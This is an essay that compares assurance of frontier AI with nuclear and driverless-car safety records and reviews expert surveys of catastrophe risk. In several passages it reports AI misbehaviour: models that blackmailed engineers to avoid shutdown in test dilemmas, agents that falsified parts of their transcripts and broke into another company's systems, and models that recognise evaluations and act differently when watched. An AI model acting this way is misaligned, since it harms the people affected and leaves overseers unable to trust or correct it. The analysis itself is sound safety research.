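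In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began to give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models could go through identical training in good behaviour and end up with different values, because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how the model was supposed to behave. The same final training is therefore not enough to make two models interchangeable in the way engineers assume valves are.

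The effects can also be useful. Anthropic had found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this out of older versions of Claude, Anthropic's model. Teaching a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on one such test to about zero, even though the training looked quite different from the test. Training on cases that closely resembled the test also improved the score, but not the results of separate audits.

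So safety training can carry over to new situations, but developers have to find out by experiment when it does. The most obvious kind of training raised the test score without improving the model's behaviour elsewhere, so the score alone would have misled developers into thinking it had worked. Results at Anthropic had not changed much by the end of the year. In the company's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affected its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

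### Tests that resemble service

When a technician starts a standby pump to test it, the pump responds much as it would in an emergency. The match is never perfect, since a real accident may bring heat, steam or flooding, but being tested does not make the pump work better. The failure rates in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) depend on this similarity, because most recorded demands on safety equipment are tests.

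AI models can often tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave several models a mix of 1,000 tests and real exchanges and asked how likely each was to be a test. If one test and one real exchange were picked at random, the best model, Google's now long-outdated Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time. The figure for people was 92 per cent.

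A model's ability to recognise tests can invalidate a statistical argument for its safety. Suppose testers run 3,000 trials and see no dangerous behaviour. By the rule of three, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of such behaviour is below 1 in 1,000. But if the model recognised 90 per cent of the trials and behaved well because of it, only the other 300 are evidence about real use, and the limit rises to 1 in 100. If it recognised all of them, the trials provide no limit. The testers may not know how many trials the model recognised.

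Recognising a test can make a model behave worse, as it did with the agents in the July incident, who knew they were being scored. Their worst conduct arose from assumptions about the scorer, which they would not have met in ordinary work. A test can therefore provoke faults that would never appear in service, as well as hide faults that would.

AI developers have one advantage over reactor operators. They can run the same model thousands of times in a day, repeat a failure exactly, and record nearly everything that happened. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, while at Three Mile Island the alarm printer ran more than an hour late. But the agents had falsified small passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the researchers checked. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also reported that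 frontier models are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

### How nuclear regulators judge AI

In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC state that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. They also consider most AI systems too complex for testing alone to give any significant assurance of safety.

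The three agencies sort uses of AI in plants by how much harm a failure could do and how much the AI acts by itself, and they do not conclude that plants should avoid AI. An AI tool that helps engineers design a safety system could do serious harm, but people have time to check its output. They may not have time to check an AI that controls equipment directly. In that case, the agencies suggest surrounding the AI with the simplest conventional equipment that will prevent its unknown failures from causing harm. If that equipment blocks every unsafe command, the plant's safety depends on the equipment, whose failure rate engineers can estimate.

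They also warn that the same AI system installed at several reactors could fail at all of them, and that AI could raise the risk without malfunctioning in any obvious way. In one of their examples, an AI system studies a plant's turbine maintenance records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip can shut down the reactor and place another demand on its safety systems. A fault tree for the reactor would not normally include the software that schedules turbine maintenance.

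Later guidance is more practical, but regulators still cannot calculate a failure rate for AI. Adelard concluded in March 2026 that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software. Conventional software is itself a modest standard by nuclear criteria, since British guidance already limited how reliable assessors could assume it to be. Adelard would still allow AI where it removes more risk than it adds, for instance by keeping people out of hazardous areas.

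ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes an exercise in which regulators and nuclear companies worked through two proposed uses of AI that involved classifying images. They found no fundamental reason why the proposals would conflict with British rules. The discussions covered tasks such as finding defects in radiographs, where training examples are scarce because nuclear manufacturers produce so few defective parts. Where a failure would have significant consequences, ONR reports that research has not yet found a suitable way to assure safety, though the right surrounding design may be enough in some applications.

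An international group that studied AI for spotting anomalies in nuclear plant data concluded that being able to explain an AI system's output was not enough for uses with high safety implications (OECD NEA, *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*). Its members wanted tight boundaries to stop the AI from operating outside the conditions it was trained on, as well as checks by fixed rules or physical models (Nuclear News, *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, 2026). In the United States, a review of more than 500 regulatory guides found the NRC's framework generally sufficient for AI, but it identified possible gaps in 71 of the guides and recommended, among other things, that the NRC develop guidance on testing for rare events.

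Most of these proposals concern AI with one narrow task inside a plant that engineers already understand, and the plant supplies the limits that the AI lacks. A frontier model that writes software, advises the public and operates other companies' computer systems has no such plant around it. The nearest equivalent is the controls that its developer and users put in place, as OpenAI's were in July.

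### The record of a billion users

More than a billion people use AI, and none of them has set off a catastrophe. This appears to be a far larger record than the nuclear industry's 15,000 reactor-years up to 2011. If ordinary conversations with a chatbot led to disaster even once in a billion times, people would know by now. Developers can also measure the rates of common failures, such as wrong answers, more precisely than any pump manufacturer can measure pump failures.

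For catastrophes, the number of users matters much less than it seems. Suppose people have held a trillion conversations with chatbots, without a catastrophe, in the four years since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The rule of three limits the rate of catastrophe to 3 in a trillion conversations. At an average of 250 billion conversations a year, that means up to 0.75 catastrophes a year, or up to a 53 per cent chance of at least one in the next year. With ten times as many conversations, the limit for each would be ten times lower, but the yearly limit would still be 0.75 because there would be ten times as many conversations each year. If use doubles or triples, the limit for the coming year would be even higher.

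That figure is the highest rate consistent with the record alone, not an estimate of the risk. There are good reasons to think the true rate has been far lower, but they come from knowledge of what the models could and could not do, and the number of users adds little to them.

Even this weak limit assumes that the system and its use stay the same, but the four years cover many different models, and people have moved from asking chatbots questions to letting agents work unsupervised for hours. It also assumes that the trials are independent. A billion users supply varied inputs, which makes their record much better than that of a thousand copies of a program running the same data. But everyone who uses a given model is testing the same design, and a fault that depends on some change in the world, or on the copies communicating with one another, could appear in many of them at once. Finally,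 people have to notice failures, and in July the company running the agents learned of the break-in after its victim did.

The hardest problem is that a catastrophic failure may require abilities that models do not yet have. Operators at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant made the same mistake that later wrecked Three Mile Island, but it did no harm because the reactor was running at 9 per cent power. A plant that always ran at 9 per cent could have repeated that mistake several times and still had a long, clean record, and people would have been wrong to take that record as evidence that full power was safe. Nobody knows whether AI is in a similar position, and the record of weaker models cannot settle the question.

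### Driverless cars

AI can build a useful track record when its task is narrow enough. Waymo's cars rely on machine learning, and by June 2026 they had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company calculated that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance.

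Waymo did the analysis itself, but its driving record has most of what a frontier model's record lacks. The cars do one job, the company counts every mile, and crashes that injure someone are hard to overlook and common enough to measure. Deaths are much rarer, at about one for every 80 million miles driven in the United States. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's total is only now reaching that distance, and the calculation also assumes no relevant change in the cars or their software over those miles.

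In November 2026 Waymo's cars mishandled situations that the company's operating record barely covered. Several drove into a section of freeway closed for construction, and one tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year.

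Waymo says these events caused no injuries or collisions, so a count of crashes would not include them. They would count as precursors, and they suggest a shared fault, since more than one car made the same mistake at the same closure. Every car in a fleet may run the same software, so one fault could make many cars misread the same construction sign, whereas one human driver's mistake does not cause other drivers to misread it. Hundreds of millions of miles of mostly ordinary driving may include very few encounters with a closed freeway and a line of police cars.

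California could respond by withdrawing one use, freeway driving, and leaving the rest. A week later, Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, where their record was strongest. Regulators would find it much harder to restrict a general-purpose model this way, because they would first have to decide which of its uses to withdraw.

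## Do AI experts' estimates of catastrophe reflect the missing record?

Surveys can partly test whether the missing record explains AI experts' estimates of catastrophe. If it does, equally well-informed people should disagree widely, because they have no shared data on which to base their estimates. When asked for reasons, experts should mention how poorly anyone understands the systems. Their estimates should also move closer together as relevant evidence arrives.

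These predictions are about how much the estimates vary, and they imply little about how high the estimates should be. For example, American regulators in the 1960s had almost no operating record for reactors, but they settled on a risk estimate of one in a million.

### The surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the largest set of estimates, collected in October 2023. The researchers invited about 20,000 people who had published in any of six leading AI venues, offered them $50 to take part, and received 2,778 responses. Respondents had to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 per cent and the mean was 9 per cent. About 42 per cent of respondents gave this outcome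 less than 5 per cent, while 38 per cent gave it at least 10 per cent.

Most respondents also answered one of three questions about AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the question, between 41 and 51 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with specialists and superforecasters. The superforecasters had a measured record of accurate predictions on short-term questions. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields gave their estimates before a meeting on existential risk.

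| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI authors, 2023 | Extremely bad long-run outcome, if machines surpass people at every task | 5% |
| AI authors, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | 5% |
| AI authors, 2023 | The same, caused by a failure to control AI | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
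| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |

Some of the variation comes from differences in the questions. The safety leaders estimated a broader outcome than the tournament's participants did, and one safety leader put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. But the safety leaders also disagreed widely when answering the same question, with estimates from 5 to 95 per cent and the middle half between 14 and 50 per cent.

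None of these groups is a random sample of informed opinion. Only 15 per cent of the AI authors replied, many of the tournament's specialists had ties to the effective altruism movement, and the safety leaders already worked on such risks.

### Do people with the same information agree?

The tournament is the best test of the first prediction, because its participants spent months exchanging arguments and could win prizes for persuading one another. The gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts remained, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 0.10 to 0.75 per cent for the superforecasters' median and 0.49 to 10 per cent for the AI experts' median.

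*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that specialists and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural hazards, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at about 0.004 per cent. Those hazards have a long geological record, and the two groups agreed about them but disagreed about AI, as the missing-record explanation predicts. But the groups also disagreed about extinction through nuclear war, which specialists put at 0.55 per cent and superforecasters at 0.074 per cent. The specialists' estimate was about seven times the superforecasters' for nuclear war and about eight times for AI. Physicists understand how nuclear weapons work, so the cause of the disagreement was not peculiar to AI. It may have been the lack of any record of human-made extinctions, or a general difference in outlook.

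Small changes in wording also move the estimates, as one would expect of estimates made without data. Among the AI authors, 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or disempowerment through a failure to control AI, but only 47 per cent gave at least that chance to the same outcome from AI in general, which includes the narrower case. Different people answered the two questions, so the four-point gap could be chance. Even so, the median was 10 per cent for the narrower question and 5 per cent for the broader one, because people answer in round numbers and the share answering at least 10 per cent was just over half in one group and just under half in the other. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates gave answers nearly a million times lower when they had first seen the odds of some unlikely events.

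Long experience doesn't remove the uncertainty either. In the 2023 survey, 58 per cent of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, as did 56 per cent of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48 per cent of those with 20 or more years in their field. A researcher who has worked on AI for 20 years has more experience with it than one who has worked on it for two, but no more catastrophes on which to base an estimate.

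Nuclear engineers' estimates varied at least as much when they had little data. Their estimates of the chance that a reactor's shutdown system would fail ran from 1 in 100 to less than 1 in 400 trillion, which is, as a ratio, a far wider range than that of the AI safety leaders' estimates. But with hardly any operating record, much of the nuclear industry was sure that a serious accident would not happen, while many AI researchers, also without a record, say that one might. A lack of data can explain the scatter in both fields, but it can't by itself explain why AI researchers are more worried than the nuclear industry was.

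### The reasons experts give

Most AI researchers expect AI systems to remain hard to understand. Grace and colleagues asked whether users in 2028 could know the true reasons for a typical leading system's choices, meaning that the system would correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way people could follow.

| Chance that users will know the true reasons | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
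| Below 10% | 26% |
| 10–40% | 35% |
| About even | 20% |
| 60–90% | 15% |
| Above 90% | 5% |

This doesn't establish that poor understanding drives their estimates of catastrophe. Showing that would require higher or more varied estimates from the people who expected opaque systems than from the others. Grace and colleagues compare risk estimates by seniority, region, employer and amount of previous thought, but not by whether respondents expected opaque systems. The anonymised responses are public, so someone else could make that comparison.

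In a 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, attributed many of AI's risks to developers not understanding how their models work inside. He argued that this also makes it hard to get solid evidence about whether models deceive people or seek power in real use. People are left with theoretical arguments, which some find compelling and others absurd, and he suggested that this might be why the debate is so polarised.

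Amodei's argument explains disagreement better than high estimates. Someone who found the theoretical arguments absurd could look at the same opaque model and put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Amodei has given a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly".

A former reliability engineer at ExxonMobil distinguishes more clearly between the missing record and the estimate of risk in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a December 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The engineer writes that engineers usually have years or decades of data and detailed causal models of a plant, whereas superintelligence has no past cases to look up. Without that record, the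 engineer can't calculate the probability of extinction, but still considers it extremely likely and says the case for this rests largely on arguments about how intelligent minds behave.

The essay also describes a case in which experts could assess a risk without a record. During the Second World War, some scientists on the American atomic bomb project feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, decided he would leave if the chance was above 3 in a million. Nobody had exploded a nuclear bomb, but the physicists were confident because they understood the mechanism and knew the relevant physical laws well enough to calculate the risk. AI experts lack both a record and that kind of understanding, and the lack of understanding may matter more.

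David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in *The Atlantic*. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* (2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to work as the aviation and nuclear industries do, with redundant safeguards that stop one human error from becoming a disaster. He complained that the industry has not even defined alignment, its term for training AI to respect human values, and that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. These complaints about poor understanding and unreliable evidence are what the missing-record explanation predicts.

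But Robinson also cited OpenAI's failure to stop its agents from going rogue during testing. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company "has thrived by trial and error". He argued that the failures that come with this approach will do more damage as the technology becomes more capable. An expert who reasons this way is worried partly because of the record that AI companies have started to build.

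Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, caused alarm in September 2026 by putting the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Axios remarks that inside an AI company such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. Hubinger himself gave a more specific reason, saying that Anthropic had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. A missing plan is a known defect, and an engineer who found a defect in a reactor design would raise the estimated risk even if similar reactors had run for decades.

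Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board that month, expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of this kind "in the very near term". He was predicting what would happen under stated conditions rather than saying that he didn't know.

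### How specialists saw nuclear and chemical risks

Psychologists and political scientists also surveyed specialists on older technologies, but few of the people they called experts ran plants. For *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked several groups to rate how risky 30 activities and technologies were. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and college students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. The 15 experts ranked it 20th. They assessed risks professionally and included a geographer, an economist, a lawyer and a biologist.

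The experts' ratings closely followed estimates of how many people each activity killed in a year. Nuclear power had killed very few, so they ranked it low for risk. In a sense these experts relied on a track record, but in 1979 that record was still too short to be much help in judging the risk of rare disasters.

In *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* (1987), Rothman and Lichter compared the views of scientists they had surveyed around 1980 with those of other influential groups. Specialists in nuclear energy were the most confident that it was safe, ahead of scientists in general and well ahead of journalists. People with left-wing political views were more likely to doubt its safety, which suggests that people's wider outlook shaped their judgement of the technology.

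In *Judgments of Chemical Risks* (1998), Mertz, Slovic and Purchase found that senior managers at a large chemical company rated the risks from chemicals lower than toxicologists did, and that the public rated them highest. Toxicologists presumably know more about poisons than managers do, so if knowledge were the only thing that reduced worry, they should have given the lowest ratings. Working for the company, or wanting to work there, probably also mattered.

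These surveys mostly collected ratings and opinions, so only the pattern of their results can be compared with AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk. In the nuclear and chemical industries, the people with the closest ties to the technology tended to be the least worried. AI researchers in industry and in universities gave the same median estimate of the chance of extinction, 5 per cent, and several of the best-known warnings come from people who run or work for AI companies. A missing record doesn't explain this contrast well, because nuclear specialists were already confident when their own record was short.

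### Selection, outlook and argument

People who fear AI are more likely to make a career of AI safety, which would raise the estimates in any survey of that field. This probably explains much of the gap between the safety leaders' 25 per cent and the AI authors' 5 per cent, though the questions also differed. But it is a poor explanation of the 5 per cent itself. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead researcher reports that AI authors who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment. They are unlikely to have joined the survey out of interest in the subject.

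Those who had thought a lot about the risk gave a median of 9 per cent. Grace and colleagues accept that thinking about the risk may raise people's estimates, or that worried people may think about it more. An appendix to their paper reports a much larger difference: 71 per cent of those who had thought more about the risk put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 per cent, compared with 34 per cent of those who had thought less. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the 38 per cent for all respondents, so the difference between 5 and 9 per cent is safer to use.

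Differences in outlook better explain why discussion fails to produce agreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and debate. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent.

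The sceptics and the worried group differed little about what AI would do in the next few years. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. The sceptics were more optimistic about this century mostly because they expected powerful AI to arrive and spread slowly, with time for people to respond. With no track record to go on, the two groups made different assumptions about how quickly the world changes. Even the most informative question they could find that would be settled by 2030 was expected to close only a small part of the gap between them.

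The third rival explanation is that experts give high estimates because particular arguments have convinced them. The survey by Grace and colleagues summarised one such argument, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that a very capable AI may carry out a request exactly as stated and still produce a result nobody wanted. Of those who considered it, 54 per cent said it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Researchers don't accept every warning, however. In the same survey, 55 per cent of those asked thought people's concerns about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of the research.

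An explanation based on specific arguments fits what Hubinger, Christiano and the former ExxonMobil engineer say about their own views. It also accounts for why these experts worry about AI in particular and not about every new technology without a record, which ignorance alone does not. But an argument can be more persuasive when there are no data to set against it, so both the arguments and the missing record may contribute to the estimates.

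### Have the estimates moved with the evidence?

In surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median published AI researcher gave an extremely bad outcome a 5 per cent chance. A separate 2019 survey of people who had published at two of the same conferences found a median of 2 per cent. Other forecasts moved much more. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the year by which researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

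This is roughly how people should behave if they respond to evidence but have little of it about catastrophe. Researchers learned a great deal from ChatGPT about what AI could do, but much less about whether more powerful systems would stay under control. High estimates did become somewhat less common. The share of authors who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent, and the mean estimate fell from 14 to 9 per cent. Grace and colleagues added four publication venues in 2023, but this probably doesn't explain the drop, because authors from the original two gave similar answers to the rest.

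The evidence has changed since then, and opinion seems to have changed with it. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, and 35 per cent chose a slower pace while 39 per cent chose a faster one. The two results are not strictly comparable, and a preference for slowing down is not an estimate of risk. Even if researchers have become more worried, they may still disagree as much as before about how likely a catastrophe is.

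None of these surveys isolates the effect of the missing record, because every respondent answered without one. To measure the effect, researchers could ask each expert for an estimate now and another that assumes AI systems of a stated ability have run for ten years without a serious incident. If an expert's first estimate came mainly from the lack of a record, the second should be much lower. Experts who believe that a dangerous system would behave well until it was strong enough to take control would hardly change their estimates, because they already expect ten years without a serious incident.

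## Should a missing record raise the estimate, lower it or rule one out?

People who agree that AI has no record of catastrophes draw different conclusions from this. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that nobody is entitled to a low estimate without evidence of safety, so developers should have to prove that their systems are safe. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, which tends to give a low estimate for something that has never happened. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not rely on any of the estimates.

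### Russell's comparison with a meltdown

In an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Russell took 1 in 10 million per year as an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. He said an acceptable chance of human extinction must then be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion, which makes today's AI "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". He did not state the AI risk he assumed, but these factors correspond to a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year, or about a 10 per cent chance of extinction spread evenly over a century.

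Russell's figures vary. Koch reports in the magazine column *Germansplaining* that Russell told a conference in Munich that people accept a 1 in a million yearly chance of a meltdown, and that AI is too dangerous by a factor of 10 million. That factor comes from dividing a 1 in 10 chance of extinction, given without a time period, by an acceptable risk of 1 in 100 million per year. It is correct only if the executives who gave the 1 in 10 figure meant within a year.

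The 1 in 10 million is a calculated figure for reactors that hardly anyone has run yet. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, an industry guide, gives the NRC's requirement for new designs as a calculated core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year. It puts the best operating plants at about 1 in a million and those likely to be built in the next decade at almost 1 in 10 million. Westinghouse claims a higher frequency, about 1 in 2 million, for its AP1000 reactor, according to WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, a critique of such figures by an anti-nuclear group. The observed rate in the count by Rose and Sweeting (2016) is one core melt per 3,700 reactor-years.

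The table varies only the meltdown rate and keeps Russell's rule that extinction should be 10 to 100 times less likely than a meltdown. The last column uses the superforecasters' median from the 2022 tournament, which works out to about 1 in 20,000 per year.

| Meltdown rate per reactor-year | Limit for extinction, per year | Excess if AI risk is 1 in 1,000 per year | Excess on the superforecasters' median |
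|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (Russell) | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 100,000 to 1 million times | 5,000 to 50,000 times |
| 1 in 10,000 (NRC requirement) | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 100 to 1,000 times | 5 to 50 times |
| 1 in 3,700 (observed) | 1 in 37,000 to 1 in 370,000 | 37 to 370 times | 2 to 18 times |

Russell's factor is therefore large mostly because he chose a design figure. His conclusion that AI is too dangerous still holds if the observed rate is used instead, though only narrowly on the superforecasters' median. The sceptics who debated AI risk for eight weeks ended with an estimate of 0.12 per cent by 2100, or about 1 in 64,000 per year, which would meet the loosest limit in the table.

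The comparison is also uneven in two ways, which would move the limit in opposite directions. Russell's meltdown rate is for one reactor, while extinction is a risk to the whole world. Four hundred reactors that each met his standard would have a 1 in 25,000 chance of a meltdown somewhere each year, so the world would be tolerating far more than 1 in 10 million. But extinction is far worse than a meltdown. The World Nuclear Association reports that the Three Mile Island meltdown harmed no one's health. Even if the average meltdown killed 1,000 people, extinction would kill 8 million times as many. Adjusting the limit for that difference in deaths would lower it to about 1 in 30 billion per year, even starting from the observed meltdown rate.

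Russell has another standard that does not depend on reactors. In pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI head Sam Altman, reported in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards, and put the acceptable level near 1 in 100 million per year. Asked whether anyone could reliably put a percentage on the actual risk, he said that would be very difficult, partly because people do not understand how the systems work. He also said he didn't know where other experts' widely quoted estimates came from.

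### Who has to prove what

Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, proposed a policy that does not need a risk estimate. He told the US Senate that developers should have to show regulators that a system is safe before releasing it, as makers of reactors, aircraft and medicines do. He conceded that "safe" is too vague a requirement for now. At a minimum, he wanted proof that a system will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers, but said a system could pass this test and still do harm.

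This is a rule about what to permit, so it is little help in estimating the probability of catastrophe. If a developer cannot show that the risk is below 1 in 100 million, it does not follow that the risk is 10 per cent, or even 1 in a million. The missing record weakens the case for a low estimate but is not evidence for a high one.

The rule would also be stricter for AI than for reactors, because regulators accept a calculated rate from reactor makers and AI developers have no comparable calculation to offer. A strict limit would therefore stop the most advanced development until somebody devised such a calculation. Russell would probably accept that, since he told the Senate that going further with current levels of safety was an unacceptable risk.

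Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Anyone who wants to restrict AI must therefore first justify the estimate behind the restriction. If neither side can prove its case, Russell's rule would stop the developer, while theirs would stop the regulator. Choosing between the rules means deciding which mistake would be worse, and only a mistake that led to extinction would be impossible to correct.

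*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the worse the possible outcome, the less evidence people should need before acting on a warning. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 despite warnings from engineers. The shuttle broke up, killing its crew. Like AI experts, those engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on, and the paper treats the difference between the two groups' positions as one of degree. That difference still matters, because the engineers had examined damaged seals from earlier flights and knew which part they expected to fail.

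### Starting from base rates

Good forecasters typically start with a base rate, which is how often an event happens in a reference class of similar cases, and then adjust it for the details of the case. To estimate whether a newly married couple will divorce, they would start with the national divorce rate before considering anything about the couple. Since people have warned of many threats to humanity and humanity has survived, this method seems to give a low starting estimate for the risk of catastrophe from AI.

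How a missing record should affect an estimate depends on what AI is compared to. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff collected possible reference classes for AI that surpasses people in general ability. He gave some cases more weight than others and summarised each class with both an arithmetic and a geometric mean. The geometric mean is much less influenced by a few high values than the arithmetic mean.

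| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that died out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.61 to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.065% |
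| Known threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |

Freitas-Groff combined and interpreted the classes in different ways and got estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for the chance that AI causes extinction by 2070. Comparing AI with the first humans, whose arrival was soon followed by the loss of many large animals, gives an estimate near the top of that range, while comparing it with asteroids and supernovas gives one near the bottom. The medians of the tournament's superforecasters and of its AI experts both fall inside the range, so the exercise can't show which group was right.

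The row for inventions rests on very little data. No invention has caused human extinction, so the figures come from a formula that counts half an extinction, just as engineers count half a failure for a check valve that has never failed. The formula gives about 6 per cent for 7 inventions and 0.6 per cent for 81, close to the ends of the range in the table. The assumed half failure hardly matters when there are tens of thousands of valve tests, but with a handful of inventions the estimate depends on that assumption and on the analyst's opinion of which inventions once seemed threatening.

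Freitas-Groff calls the work rough, and it contains at least one mistake, a geometric mean for current AI systems that is higher than the highest value in its class. He also responds to the complaint that such exercises end in "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, and that people can at least see which one they must rely on to reach a high or a low number. This makes the exercise modestly useful. Most of his classes give little support to the view that extinction is more likely than not, and few would support a probability of one in a million.

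### The case against any number

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they object to using probabilities of AI catastrophe in public policy. This is because, they argue, a forecaster can justify an estimate to a sceptic in only three ways, and none of them works for AI.

An inductive estimate comes from past cases, as when an insurer prices a policy from the accidents of similar drivers. Some critics think extinction through AI has no usable reference class of past cases, and that neither animal extinctions nor the industrial revolution can help predict whether people will lose control of a superintelligence.

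A deductive estimate comes from a trusted model of how something works. Nobody has recorded a catastrophic asteroid impact, but astronomers can estimate the chance of one because they have counted thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. A reactor's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is also largely deductive. For AI, the unknowns include future inventions and government decisions, and nobody has a comparable model of those.

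That leaves subjective estimates, which rest on the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call them "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 per cent or less. The forecasters' written reasons included few quantitative models.

A forecaster's past successes are a poor substitute for the missing record because they provide little evidence of how well the forecaster estimates very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. By one common scoring rule, if the two answered different questions, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster scored better. If they answered the same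 questions, it would take roughly 100,000, which is still more than any human forecaster answers.

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make predictions, but in vaguer words such as "negligible". They also cite useful forecasts of events with no obvious reference class. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, while some commentators still expected no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. But that question had an answer within weeks, and forecasters could learn from thousands of earlier questions about wars and elections.

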